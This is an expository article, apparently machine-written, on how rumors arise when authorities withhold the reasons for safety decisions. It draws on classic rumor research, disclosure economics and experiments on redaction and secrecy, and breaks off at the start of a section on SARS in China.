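# Rumors when the reasons for safety decisions are kept confidential

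## What rumors are and why withheld reasons feed them

A rumor is an unverified claim, true or false, that people pass on to make sense of an uncertain or threatening situation. Psychologists began to study rumors in the early twentieth century, and the subject became urgent during the Second World War because governments feared that rumors would damage morale. Much of the research since then applies to cases in public health, drug regulation and computer security where an authority acts on a danger without saying what it is.

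A safety decision is a step taken to prevent harm, such as suspending a product, delaying a release or ordering a withdrawal. Officials can have good reasons to say little about one. Disclosing the details might help attackers, start a panic or breach a legal duty of confidentiality. Officials often settle for partial disclosure, announcing the decision or some of the reasons for it and withholding the rest.

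General Motors did something similar with a business decision in the early 1990s. It announced that it would soon close its plant in Ypsilanti, Michigan, but did not tell the workers why, when or how. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, list the rumors that followed among the workers, including that the plant would stay open to build the Saturn, that it would build the next Chevrolet Monte Carlo, and that the Japanese would take it over. Each rumor contradicted the one thing GM had told them, that the plant would close. Without knowing the reasons, the workers apparently did not quite believe the decision.

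### Unverified is not the same as false

The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia define rumors as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation" that arise where people face ambiguity or danger and that help them understand it and manage the risk. A rumor is a statement, not a question or an order, and it circulates, unlike a private suspicion. It is relevant because the people who repeat it think it could matter to what they do. It is unverified because the evidence behind it is weak at the time of telling, even if it turns out to be true. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, people traded explanations of what had destroyed the city. Some said the Allies had used a fine mist of gasoline, and others said the bomb drew its energy from the splitting of small particles. The second explanation was correct, but it was still a rumor because the people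 passing it on had no secure evidence for it.

Unlike rumor, news has been confirmed, at least in principle. Gossip is talk that passes judgment on individuals, and it can be well founded. People use it to form bonds, enforce norms and raise their own standing. If colleagues say that an inspector left because of an affair, that is gossip, whereas an unconfirmed claim that she left because she found a crack in the dam is a rumor, and it matters to people downstream. Some talk is both, and DiFonzo and Bordia give the affair between President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky as an example.

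Misinformation is false content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Using either word requires knowing something about whether the content is true. Emma Spiro and Kate Starbird, who study online rumors at the University of Washington, explain in *Rumors Have Rules* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that their team returned to the older word "rumor" while tracking claims about the 2022 US elections because it let them assess a claim before anyone had established whether it was true. It also spared them the loss of credibility that comes from labeling a claim false when it later turns out to be possible, as others had done with the theory that COVID-19 began with a laboratory leak. *Rumors on the Agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes rumor from both truth and lies.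 The neutral word suits claims about confidential decisions especially well, because the people best able to check those claims are keeping the reasons confidential.

### Importance times ambiguity

The best-known theory of why rumors arise comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists who studied wartime rumors. In a 1945 essay on their main findings, reprinted in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1954), they argued that rumor needs both ambiguous evidence and a subject that matters to people. They traced this ambiguity, meaning a lack of clear, trusted evidence, to having no news, to equally credible reports that conflict, or to distrust of the officials and censors who control the news.

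Allport and Postman's leading case was Pearl Harbor. After the Japanese attack of December 1941, Americans told one another that the fleet was gone and that the government did not dare admit it. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent thought so. Three days later, President Roosevelt devoted a broadcast to denying the rumors. On February 25, the researchers asked an equivalent group the same question. About two thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater, compared with about 44 percent of those who knew of it. Allport and Postman took this as a measure of how far rumor can resist the highest authority in the country. But the Navy later disclosed that the official report had understated the damage, so many of the doubters were right.

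In their 1947 book *The Psychology of Rumor* the two psychologists condensed the theory into a formula, in which R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i the importance of the subject to the people concerned, a the ambiguity of the evidence, and ∼ stands for "varies with":

R ∼ i × a

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity instead of adding them, it predicts no rumor when either is zero. People do not spread rumors about a mystery that bores them, or about a serious matter on which the facts are plain. The effect of each factor also depends on the other. On an arbitrary scale, one more unit of ambiguity adds 2 units of rumor about a subject with an importance of 2, but 8 units about a subject with an importance of 8. The formula therefore implies that withholding reasons adds the most rumor when the subject is a danger to the public. An authority that announces a safety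 decision without giving reasons raises both factors, because the announcement alerts people to a danger but leaves it undefined.

The formula is less precise than the numbers in that example suggest. Allport and Postman adapted it from the psychologist Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions rather than deriving it from data on rumors, and later researchers struggled to measure "importance". The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his encyclopedia article *Rumor*, grants that the formula names the important variables but adds that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship between them. The safest reading is that rumor needs both conditions, whether or not the arithmetic is right.

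Ralph Rosnow, an American psychologist, revised the theory by adding anxiety and belief to importance and uncertainty. *Consumer Rumors and Corporate Communications* (Steele, Smith and McBroom, 1999) reviews the findings behind the revision. Contrary to the original theory, some researchers found that people more readily repeated rumors they thought unimportant, probably because someone who spreads a false report on a serious matter risks angering those who believed it. Belief matters most when the stakes are high, because people hesitate to repeat a story they doubt if it could have grave consequences. The effect of belief also depends on anxiety. Very anxious people pass a rumor on whether or not it seems true, people with little anxiety do not bother to examine it, and only those in the middle consider whether it is true before repeating it.

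The experiments behind this are small. In *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*, Walker and Beckerle (1987) had 24 college students wait to retake an examination orally. Half saw a classmate fail it, while the others went over easy sample questions. The frightened students repeated rumors more eagerly. Field evidence is similar but less consistent. Pezzo and Beckstead studied rumors after a student's sudden death from meningitis and during the sniper shootings around Washington, DC. In *A Multilevel Analysis of Rumor Transmission*, they note that earlier work links transmission fairly consistently to anxiety about the rumor itself, and less consistently to belief or to anxiety about the situation. Anxiety and belief may not be separate causes. *Factors Influencing Rumour Re-Spreading in a Public Health Crisis*, a study of middle-aged and older people during the COVID-19 pandemic,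 found that anxiety led them to repeat a rumor about brine mouthwash partly by making them believe it.

### News that people make for themselves

*Improvised news* (Shibutani, 1966) describes a rumor as a group's working answer to a question that no trusted source has answered. Shibutani studied groups that had to decide what to do in a crisis, including Japanese Americans whom the US government interned during World War II. In his account, when people need information and official channels supply too little of it or are not trusted, they turn to one another. They pool what they have seen and heard, argue over it, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. Allport and Postman had attributed rumors largely to the individual teller's faulty memory and need to vent fear or hostility, which Shibutani thought misjudged the people who spread them.

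Rumors arise when demand for news exceeds the supply of trusted news. Demand rises when people face a sudden change or await a decision that will affect them, and it falls once the question is settled. Supply shrinks when a disaster cuts communications or officials censor the news. Shibutani observes that censorship also raises demand, because people who know about it become more eager for unofficial news. An announcement that mentions secret reasons should have the same effect, because the public learns from it that there is something to find out.

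Most of the evidence comes from case studies. In one, Leon Festinger and his colleagues traced a false rumor in a housing project that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school there was a communist. It had reached 62 percent of residents with children aged one to five and 28 percent of the others, so it spread more among the people the nursery school concerned. A larger test came from Iben Browning's prediction that a massive earthquake would strike the New Madrid fault zone around December 3, 1990. The earthquake never came, but before that date the Disaster Research Center surveyed a random sample of 1,042 households in Memphis, Tennessee. In *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001), the center's researchers found that people who used official sources also tended to use informal ones, as Shibutani's model predicts, but that a large number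 had consulted neither. The threat of an earthquake did not by itself create much demand for news in those households, and the researchers concluded that the model needs to account for local culture and whom people know.

Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, objects that the formula and Shibutani's account both treat ambiguity as a gap in information that someone could fill. He argues that people often produce the ambiguity themselves. Terry Ann Knopf, who studied rumors during the American race riots of the late 1960s, concluded that ambiguity grows out of existing conflict, and that without the hostility between the parties, much of the uncertainty about an event would disappear. Ralph Rosnow and Gary Alan Fine added that a free press can increase ambiguity, since outlets contradict one another. In 1969, a rumor spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier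 and been replaced by a lookalike, even though McCartney was alive and available to refute it.

These objections limit what an authority can expect from openness, because published reasons will not satisfy people who already regard the authority as an enemy. But the objections do not justify secrecy. When an authority gives no reasons, its supporters notice as well as its enemies, and the supporters then have nothing with which to answer the hostile account.

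### What retelling does to a story

To see how a rumor changes as people pass it on, Allport and Postman ran a version of the game "telephone" with more than forty groups, including students, soldiers, hospital patients and police officials. One person, who could not see the picture, heard a description of it with about twenty details and repeated it to a second person, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. The essay that Schramm reprinted describes three changes to the description.

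Leveling is the loss of detail as a story is retold. In eleven experiments, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six tellings, most of them at the start, and the short version that remained then barely changed. In sharpening, the surviving details become more prominent. One figure became four in the retellings, and a train standing in a station was described as moving. In assimilation, details change to fit what listeners already expect. An ambulance carrying explosives was described as carrying medical supplies, and in more than half of the experiments with one picture, the retellings moved a razor from a white man's hand to a Black man's.

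Tellers also sharpened stories that seemed incomplete by adding explanations, and this form of sharpening matters most where reasons are missing. When one subject received a garbled account of a subway scene, he inferred that there must have been an accident, and everyone after him repeated the accident as part of the story. A safety decision announced without reasons is also incomplete. If people do the same outside the laboratory, someone early in the chain will supply a cause, and later listeners will not be able to tell the guess from the announcement.

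Allport and Postman's experiments do not support their conclusion that rumor is never a valid guide to belief. They acknowledged that, unlike people spreading rumors in ordinary life, their subjects spoke before an audience, were trying to be accurate and could not question the previous speaker. They argued that most of these conditions should have made the reports more accurate than real rumors. The ban on questions worked the other way, and it seems to matter a good deal. Theodore Caplow found that many rumors among American soldiers in the South Pacific grew more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard, dropped details that officers denied and stopped listening to unreliable sources. Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick studied a case even closer to an unexplained decision. The principal of a girls' school took four students out of class without explanation, and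 the researchers planted a rumor that linked the removal to some missing examinations. They found no distortion as the rumor spread. Shibutani, who cites both studies, adds that some rumors also gather details as neighbors bring further reports to support the central theme.

Rumors do not necessarily decay as people pass them on. Much depends on whether those people can check them, and confidentiality takes away that check. Caplow's soldiers could ask an officer whether a story was false, but an official who has promised to say nothing cannot answer that question for the public.

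### How rumors harden

A rumor hardens when it becomes a settled belief that new evidence or denials no longer change. Repetition contributes to this because people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true once they have met it before, which psychologists have called the illusory truth effect since the 1970s. Nicholas DiFonzo's encyclopedia article *Rumors* describes a Wall Street stockbroker who at first doubted a false rumor that the Clinton White House was hiding the truth about the death of its aide Vince Foster. He began to give it credence only because he had heard it several times. Memory can also contribute through what Steele and colleagues describe as the sleeper effect. People forget who told them a claim sooner than they forget the claim, so a story they rejected because of its source can come back to mind without the source.

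People also tend to leave out their doubts when they pass on a rumor. Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, in *Could This Be True?*, coded Twitter posts about six rumors that followed the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing and the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. In five of the six, fewer than a quarter of the posts expressed any uncertainty.

Groups can pressure their members to accept a rumor. DiFonzo cites an observational study of prison inmates who discussed which of them was informing on the others until they reached a consensus, then demanded that everyone accept it. Shibutani argues more generally that doubters face pressure to conform once a view prevails, and that seeing others act on a rumor makes it more credible. When opinion splits, each side can become more fixed in its view. Barbara Suczek, who studied the McCartney rumor, found that believers and skeptics withdrew into camps and defended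 their positions, whereas Shibutani's model would predict that they would reason together toward an answer.

Researchers disagree about denials. Shibutani calls them usually ineffective because a rumor would not have developed unless people found it plausible. DiFonzo, who relies more on experiments, concludes that a denial generally reduces belief, especially when listeners consider its source honest and well informed. The Pearl Harbor figures support both views, since belief was about 24 points lower after the president's denial, but 44 percent were unmoved. Trust seems to explain much of the difference. In 1954, residents of the Seattle area found pits in their car windshields and blamed fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The story collapsed soon after scientists and local officials refuted it, which Spiro and Starbird attribute to high public trust in those authorities at the time.

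Where trust is missing, people can work a denial into the rumor itself. In Orléans, France, in 1969, a rumor spread that shop owners, most of them Jewish, were drugging young women in dress boutiques and selling them into sex slavery. After an intense public campaign against the rumor, townspeople still told researchers that there is no smoke without fire. Attempts to debunk the McCartney rumor only fed the part of it that alleged a cover-up. Donovan saw the same thing in internet newsgroups that discussed a tale of child abductions at shopping malls and Disney parks. When skeptics asked why no newspaper had reported the kidnappings, the tellers answered that the management had paid everyone to keep quiet, which left the tale better defended than before.

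An authority with a secret can reveal it by denying false rumors, because each true denial leaves fewer possible explanations. If the authority denies three explanations and declines to comment on a fourth, it suggests that the fourth is true.

### What people can infer from silence

Inference from silence means drawing a conclusion when someone who could explain does not. It need not be paranoid. Suppose an authority handles 100 cases, of which 10 are serious and 90 harmless. It stays silent in 9 of the serious cases (90 percent) and 18 of the harmless ones (20 percent), so 9 of the 27 silent cases are serious. An outsider who knows only that the authority is silent should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that a case is serious from 10 percent to one in three.

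The result depends on how much more often the authority is silent when something is wrong than when nothing is. In this example it is silent 4.5 times as often, and the odds of a serious case rise by the same factor, from 1:9 to 1:2. If the authority is silent in every case, outsiders learn nothing from its silence, and the chance of a serious case stays at 10 percent. The table keeps the share of serious cases at 10 percent and varies how often the authority is silent.

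| Silent when the case is serious | Silent when the case is harmless | Chance that a silent case is serious |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 83% |
| 90% | 20% | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Some agencies "neither confirm nor deny" because a single reassuring denial would turn every later refusal into a hint. The US Navy has long refused to say whether any particular ship carries nuclear weapons, including ships that carry none. The Central Intelligence Agency gave the same kind of answer in the 1970s to a request for records about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship it had used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and American lawyers still call this a "Glomar response". Under such a policy, an agency with nothing to hide must repeatedly give up the chance to say so. The policy can also hide only whether there is anything to know, and once an authority has visibly suspended a product,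 the public already knows that there is.

Outsiders seldom know how often an authority keeps quiet about harmless matters, so they guess based on how much they trust it. Someone who thinks officials gladly announce good news and hide only the bad will use the top row of the table. Someone who thinks officials are secretive about everything will use one of the lower rows. Both can reason correctly from the same silence, yet one can arrive at 83 percent and the other at 14 percent. In laboratory tests of such inferences, by DiFonzo's account, a company's "no comment" left people as suspicious as the rumor alone did.

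The economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, silence cannot last. Suppose a product has a safety grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and its manufacturer knows the grade and can prove it at no cost. Buyers don't know the grade, but they know everything else. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would assume the average grade, 3, so firms with a 4 or 5 would do better to publish. Buyers would then know that a silent firm has a 1, 2 or 3 and would assume 2, so firms with a 3 would publish. The average of the rest would fall to 1.5, and firms with a 2 would publish as well. Only firms with a 1 would have no reason to publish, and buyers would know that any silent firm has that grade. Economists call this process unraveling.

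In practice, plenty of firms and agencies stay silent without everyone assuming the worst. Ronald Dye gave one reason in 1985: outsiders may not know whether the silent party has any information. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and there is a one-in-four chance that its manager has learned nothing about it. Managers who know the value will disclose it if it is above 33 and otherwise stay silent. Half of the silent firms then have nothing to report and are worth 50 on average. The other half are hiding values that average about 17. Investors cannot tell the two groups apart, so they value a silent firm at 33, and a manager who knows the value is 25 gains by saying nothing. Unraveling stops because managers with bad news can pass for managers who know nothing.

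Safety decisions fit Dye's model better than Milgrom's and Grossman's. A regulator may be silent because its investigation is unfinished, because the law forbids it to speak, because publication would show attackers where the flaw is, or because its reasons are weak and it would rather not defend them. The public sees the same silence in all these cases. Unraveling also assumes that providing proof does no harm, but proof about an unpatched security flaw could cause the harm that the decision was meant to prevent. It would thus be a mistake to treat silence as an admission, or to treat an appeal to confidentiality as a sign of good reasons, since officials with bad reasons can make the same appeal.

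### Decision, reasons, evidence, procedure

An authority that makes a safety decision, such as a water company that shuts a reservoir, can be open about some things and secret about others. There are at least four things it could disclose: the decision itself, the reasons for it, the evidence behind those reasons, and the procedure used to reach it.

If the company hides its decision to close the site, there may be no rumors until a resident notices the locked gates, because nobody knows there is anything to explain. After that, people will want an explanation for the secrecy as well as the closure. If the company announces the closure without the reasons, people will ask what is wrong with the water, and some will suspect poison, a cracked wall or a terrorist threat. If it gives the reason, such as a bacterium, but withholds the laboratory results, people will argue about whether it is telling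 the truth and how bad the contamination is. If it withholds the procedure, nobody outside knows who ordered the closure, what test triggered it, who checked the test or what would end it, so people will speculate about the company's motives, such as wanting to sell the land.

The four differ in how much harm revealing them could do. Laboratory results or the details of a threat may be useful to someone who wants to do harm. The name of the official who decides, the standard she applies and the date of the next review rarely are. Public relations officers surveyed by DiFonzo and Bordia rated stating the values and procedures that will guide a change, explaining how managers will make decisions, and confirming true rumors among the most effective ways to prevent rumors. These are the opinions of experienced practitioners, not measurements, but the arithmetic in the table gives them some support.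 If the water company publishes a rule that it never comments on the cause of a closure until an outside laboratory has reported, its silence no longer helps residents tell a serious case from a harmless one, and a resident can move from the second row of the table to the last. The company also has to follow the rule when its own first tests come back clean and worried customers are calling, even though it will badly want to break it.

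## Studies that measured what withheld information does to belief

Case histories show that rumors follow secrecy, but they rarely separate the effect of the secrecy from the effect of the event. A plane crash, for example, frightens people whether or not officials explain it. To isolate the effect of withholding information, researchers have to compare similar people who face the same event but are told different amounts about it. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tried this with students, factory workers and survey panels. Some found that secrecy makes people more suspicious, while others found that it makes a claim more convincing.

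### A denial that repeated the wrong figures

The Pearl Harbor survey of February 1942 became a before-and-after study almost by accident, because Allport and Postman had questioned the first 200 or so students before learning that President Roosevelt would address the rumors. Robert Knapp, a teaching fellow at Harvard, gave the students the test, and the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported the results in *Rumors and Propaganda Broadcast On Radio Aid Axis, Allport Thinks*. According to the article, 140 students thought the damage was greater than Navy Secretary Frank Knox had reported, which fits the 68 percent that Allport and Postman gave. But the article puts the doubters after the speech at 48 percent, while Allport and Postman put them at 44.

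Both figures could be right, because the 44 percent covers only students who knew of the speech. If one student in six did not know of it, the figure for the whole second group would be 48 percent.

The fall in the share of doubtful students from 68 to 44 percent is too large to put down to chance, since the margin for two groups of that size is roughly 10 points. The speech itself probably changed minds. If trusting students had simply been more likely to tune in, those who missed the speech should have been more doubtful than the first group, but they were about the same.

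However, the official account was too low, so the broadcast persuaded about a quarter of the students who knew of it to give up a correct belief. Allport did not see it that way at the time. He told The Harvard Crimson that the rumors in circulation "play right into the hands of enemy agents", and he and Postman called the doubters "rumor-believers" in their essay.

The survey question also grouped students who correctly suspected that the Navy had left out a few damaged ships with students who wrongly thought the fleet was gone, and counted them all as doubters.

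No group of students learned the true losses, so the survey measured the effect of a denial but not the effect of disclosure. The damage at Pearl Harbor was also not the main subject of wartime rumor. The essay in Schramm cites an analysis of 1,000 rumors from across the United States in 1942, in which 25 percent expressed fear and 66 percent expressed hostility toward some group, such as the Army, the Russians, Jews or Black Americans. Much wartime rumor therefore had little to do with censored information.

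### One plant informed, the other left to wonder

*Communication with Employees Following a Merger* (Schweiger and DeNisi, 1991) came closer to testing disclosure directly by comparing two plants of a company that had just announced a merger. Employees in one plant received a "realistic merger preview", based on the idea of telling job applicants both the good and bad sides of a job. It included a newsletter, a telephone hotline and meetings about what the merger would mean for people's jobs. Employees in the other plant received limited information, much as the General Motors workers in Ypsilanti had.

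The researchers measured employees' attitudes four times, starting before the merger announcement. The preview reduced the merger's harmful effects on stress, uncertainty, job satisfaction and trust in the company. The benefit lasted for the whole study, and some measures returned to about their levels before the announcement.

The study compared only two plants, so the effect of a better manager or some unrelated trouble at one of them during those months could be mistaken for an effect of the preview. The preview also gave employees more than information, because a hotline shows people that someone is willing to answer them, which could be reassuring even when the answer is "we don't know yet". The study measured how employees felt and not which rumors they believed, so its evidence about rumor is indirect, through uncertainty and anxiety.

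Later work on mergers mostly agrees but is less conclusive about cause. Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004), in *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, surveyed pilots whose airline was being taken over by another, with 140, 126 and 104 pilots responding in three successive rounds. Communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty. But the study did not assign some pilots to hear more than others, and the most discontented may have stopped responding. Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) describe a rule of thumb among merger researchers that more communication is better, but caution that different types may affect employees quite differently.

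### Documents with parts blacked out

Governments often publish documents with passages blacked out, or redacted, so readers can see exactly where something is missing. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) tested how redactions affect belief in a conspiracy theory.

The researchers wanted a theory that people knew and found plausible but that most had neither accepted nor rejected. They chose one about TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators concluded that fuel vapor in a tank had ignited. According to a persistent rumor, the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

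In the first experiment, in spring 2014, 2,524 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, read a short article that presented the official explanation and the missile theory even-handedly. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One read three government documents that supported the official explanation: a transcript of radio traffic, a summary of radar evidence and the report's conclusion. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so both groups saw the same words. The control group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook.

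Everyone then rated five statements, such as one claiming that a missile fired by the US military had brought down the plane, on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores meant more belief in the conspiracy. The researchers also counted the people whose average score was above the midpoint.

Unexplained redactions may look suspicious, so in August 2015 the team repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants and added a note for those who saw the black boxes. The note explained that the government had removed details of airline procedures and military operations to protect aviation safety and national security.

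| | Recipes | Documents without boxes | Same documents with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no reason given: average belief | 2.60 | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| 2014: share above the midpoint | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| 2015, reason given: average belief | 2.64 | 2.35 | 2.50 |
| 2015: share above the midpoint | 29% | 20% | 24% |

Reading unredacted documents lowered belief in the conspiracy in both experiments. Redactions cancelled about 70 percent of that reduction in the 2014 experiment and about half of it in the 2015 experiment. People who read the redacted versions were no more suspicious than people who read no documents.

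The data don't establish whether the reason given in 2015 offset part of the boxes' effect on belief. The boxes raised average belief by 0.19 points in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second, and the gap between those numbers is smaller than the standard error of either. The two experiments also took place 16 months apart with different people. Measuring the reason's effect would have required giving it to some participants and withholding it from others in the same experiment. A note that the government had removed details of military operations was also not very reassuring to readers who had just heard the claim that the Navy shot down the plane.

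The team had expected the redaction boxes to raise belief most among people inclined toward conspiracy theories, identified by their agreement with statements such as "Politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil." In 2014, the boxes raised belief by 0.28 points among people without that inclination and by 0.13 among those with it. In 2015, the increases were 0.06 and 0.17, respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically reliable, so the safest reading is that redactions affect ordinary readers too.

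The participants were younger than the US public, with nearly half of them under 30. They answered within minutes of reading, so the experiments measured first reactions, not whether beliefs became firmer over time. Nyhan and colleagues think that real redactions, which remove text, would have a larger effect than their imitation ones, which did not. That seems likely where the missing passage would have answered the reader's question, but it is less obvious where only a telephone number is blacked out.

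In a post on the research, Nyhan (2016) applied the finding to the "28 pages", a chapter of a congressional report on the September 11 attacks that the US government kept secret for more than a decade. Nyhan argues that withholding the pages fueled claims that the government was suppressing evidence of Saudi complicity. This example is less clear-cut than the experiment, because the chapter, most of which was released in July 2016, did concern possible Saudi links to the hijackers, though much of it consisted of leads that investigators had not confirmed. People who had guessed the subject from the secrecy were right, but on the available evidence they had overstated what the chapter proved.

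### The same information, labeled secret

Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, found that people use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, of assuming that secret information must be good information. This is nearly the opposite of the suspicion toward the government that a black box may cause.

In the first of three experiments, participants who had to make recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information. In the second, participants judged documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council, and rated a document more highly when it was presented as secret than when it was presented as public. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers' article in The New York Times, describes the documents as real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should intervene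 to stop a sale of fighter jets between two foreign countries. The government had since released them under the Freedom of Information Act. Participants also thought national security decisions were wiser when officials had based them on information labeled secret, even though the information was the same.

Trusting information more because it is secret can be reasonable. Sources and Methods (2013), a blog on intelligence analysis, lists the researchers' reasons for this shortcut, starting with the fact that secret information is sometimes better than public information, especially where rivals are trying to outwit each other. A government that has intercepted a message about an attack, for example, knows something that newspapers don't. The error is to trust any document more just because it is marked secret. The researchers made their argument in public just after the 2013 revelation that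 the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records, when officials were defending the program partly with evidence they would not show.

These experiments cover only U.S. foreign policy. It is unclear whether people would give the same credit to a drug company or a software firm. If they did, a rumor that seemed to come from a confidential memo would also gain credibility from its supposed secrecy.

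### How much suspicion silence deserves

In the simplest economic models, people assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and can show it to a second player, the receiver, or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high guess, whatever the number is. The sender is like a manufacturer that knows its own safety grade, and the receiver is like a customer.

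As expected, senders showed the good numbers and hid the bad ones. They also predicted fairly accurately how receivers would respond. But without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were less skeptical than the theory predicts and guessed too high when the sender stayed silent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that senders always hide a 1, hide a 2 half of the time and show every other number. The average hidden number is then 1.33. If receivers guess 2 whenever they see nothing, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing. If receivers guessed 1.33, senders with a 2 would do better to show it, so this pattern of hiding depends on receivers being too trusting.

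The result seems to contradict the redaction experiments. People in the game were too trusting of senders who were hiding bad news, whereas with Flight 800, redactions that hid nothing made people more suspicious. Part of the explanation may be that a blank in a game is easier to overlook than a blacked-out passage. Every sender in the game also knew the number and was free to show it, so silence was always a choice. Receivers may have brought into the game a degree of trust that is reasonable in ordinary life, where silence often has innocent causes.

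This makes the laboratory figure a poor guide to how suspicious people should be of, say, a drug regulator that is legally required to say nothing. The finding about feedback is still worth taking seriously, because people learn what silence means by finding out later what it concealed. They can't do that if an authority never reveals its reasons, even years later.

### Reasons given afterwards

Political scientists have studied the same problem in terms of legitimacy, which in this research means whether people accept a decision or the way it was made. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) call the usual assumption that openness increases acceptance rather naive. They used short descriptions of imagined situations in which representatives make decisions in schools, and told only some participants the reasoning behind a decision.

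People who learned the reasoning behind a decision were more willing to accept the procedure. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors still gained a good deal of acceptance when they explained themselves carefully afterwards. Opening the whole meeting increased acceptance further only when participants argued respectfully and rationally. If members would bicker or trade favors in an open meeting, the authority may do better to meet privately and publish a good written explanation.

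That is encouraging for an authority that has to keep a discussion private, since it can still publish its reasons, but it doesn't help when the reasons themselves must stay secret, as with an unpatched security flaw.

Explanation does not always work, either. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) tries to explain earlier findings that openness can lower acceptance, arguing that openness helps less when a decision involves trade-offs over human life, death or well-being. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), which summarizes the work for public managers, the conclusion rests on an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, and the effect of transparency differed between policy areas. Psychologists use the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money or convenience.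 An explanation that mentions the price of a treatment makes the weighing visible, and some people object to the weighing more than to the result.

Many safety decisions fall in this category. A regulator that leaves a drug on sale because it prevents more deaths than it causes has an excellent reason that some people would find repellent. The experiments measured whether people accept a decision, not whether it deserves acceptance, so they do not show that silence is better. An authority should not expect gratitude for publishing its reasoning, but a hostile reaction does not prove that it should have kept its reasons secret.

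Secrecy about how a policy is made can also lower people's opinion of the policy. *Wheeling and Dealing Behind Closed Doors* reports a survey experiment in a representative panel of Germans. Complaints about the European Union's secret trade talks with the United States and with Canada prompted the study. Participants supported a policy less if its negotiators had worked without transparency, even when they knew nothing else against it.

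### When secrecy persuades and when it backfires

An authority that cannot publish its reasons can still explain why they are secret. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* tested three such explanations by randomly assigning them to respondents. They generally disliked secret negotiations, but found them more acceptable if the secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

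This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 redaction experiment, in which the redactions still had their effect when a national security reason was given, because the two studies measured different things. The redaction experiment measured what people thought had brought down a plane, while this study measured whether they found secrecy acceptable. A person can agree that the government is entitled to protect military details and still wonder whether those details include a missile. An authority that gives a good reason for its silence may therefore persuade people to accept the silence but not to believe its account.

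The secrecy heuristic and the redaction effect can be reconciled in a similar way. Participants who rated the 1995 policy papers could read the contents and learned something about the source from the word "secret", while participants who saw black boxes were missing information. The government's role also differed. In the foreign policy experiments it was advising on other countries' jets, and nobody had accused it of anything. In the Flight 800 experiments it was the suspect, and every participant had read the accusation a few minutes earlier. Secrecy seems to strengthen whichever explanation people already have in mind.

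Research on leaks has found something similar. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy", in which officials selectively reveal secrets, for instance by speaking to reporters anonymously. Its two survey experiments on nationally representative samples indicate that such hints can increase support for the use of military force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. The public knows little in this case too, but it gets a favorable hint from insiders rather than an accusation from critics.

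If this reading is right, an unexplained safety decision is an especially bad case, because the two effects of secrecy, which otherwise oppose each other, both make the danger seem greater. Suppose an agency grounds a type of aircraft and says only that it has confidential evidence. People who trust the agency will assume the evidence is very strong, since it is secret and the agency acted on it, while people who distrust the agency will assume it is hiding how bad things are. Both groups will conclude that the danger is grave, and the agency will find this hard to correct if the real reason was a modest precaution. None of the experiments tested this directly. A new experiment could give participants the same announcement with and without a mention of confidential evidence, and ask how dangerous they think the aircraft is.

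Track record probably matters too, although the evidence for it is thinner. In the essay Schramm reprinted, Allport and Postman observed that as the war went on, Americans came to trust their news services more and rumors subsided. They thought the two were connected, but the war was also going better by then, and good news is easier to publish.

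## The secrecy over SARS in China, 2002 to 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome, or SARS, is a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus that spread out of southern China in the winter of 2002 to 2003. By July 2003 it had reached 29 countries and regions, and 774 of the 8,096 known patients had died. For most of the first five months, Chinese officials hid from the public how many people were ill. Unlike participants in the Flight 800 experiments, who read about a crash many years in the past, people in Guangzhou and Beijing had to make decisions about their own safety, such as whether to get on a bus. Doctors later counted the cases, so many of the rumors can be compared with the records.

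### A state secret in Guangdong

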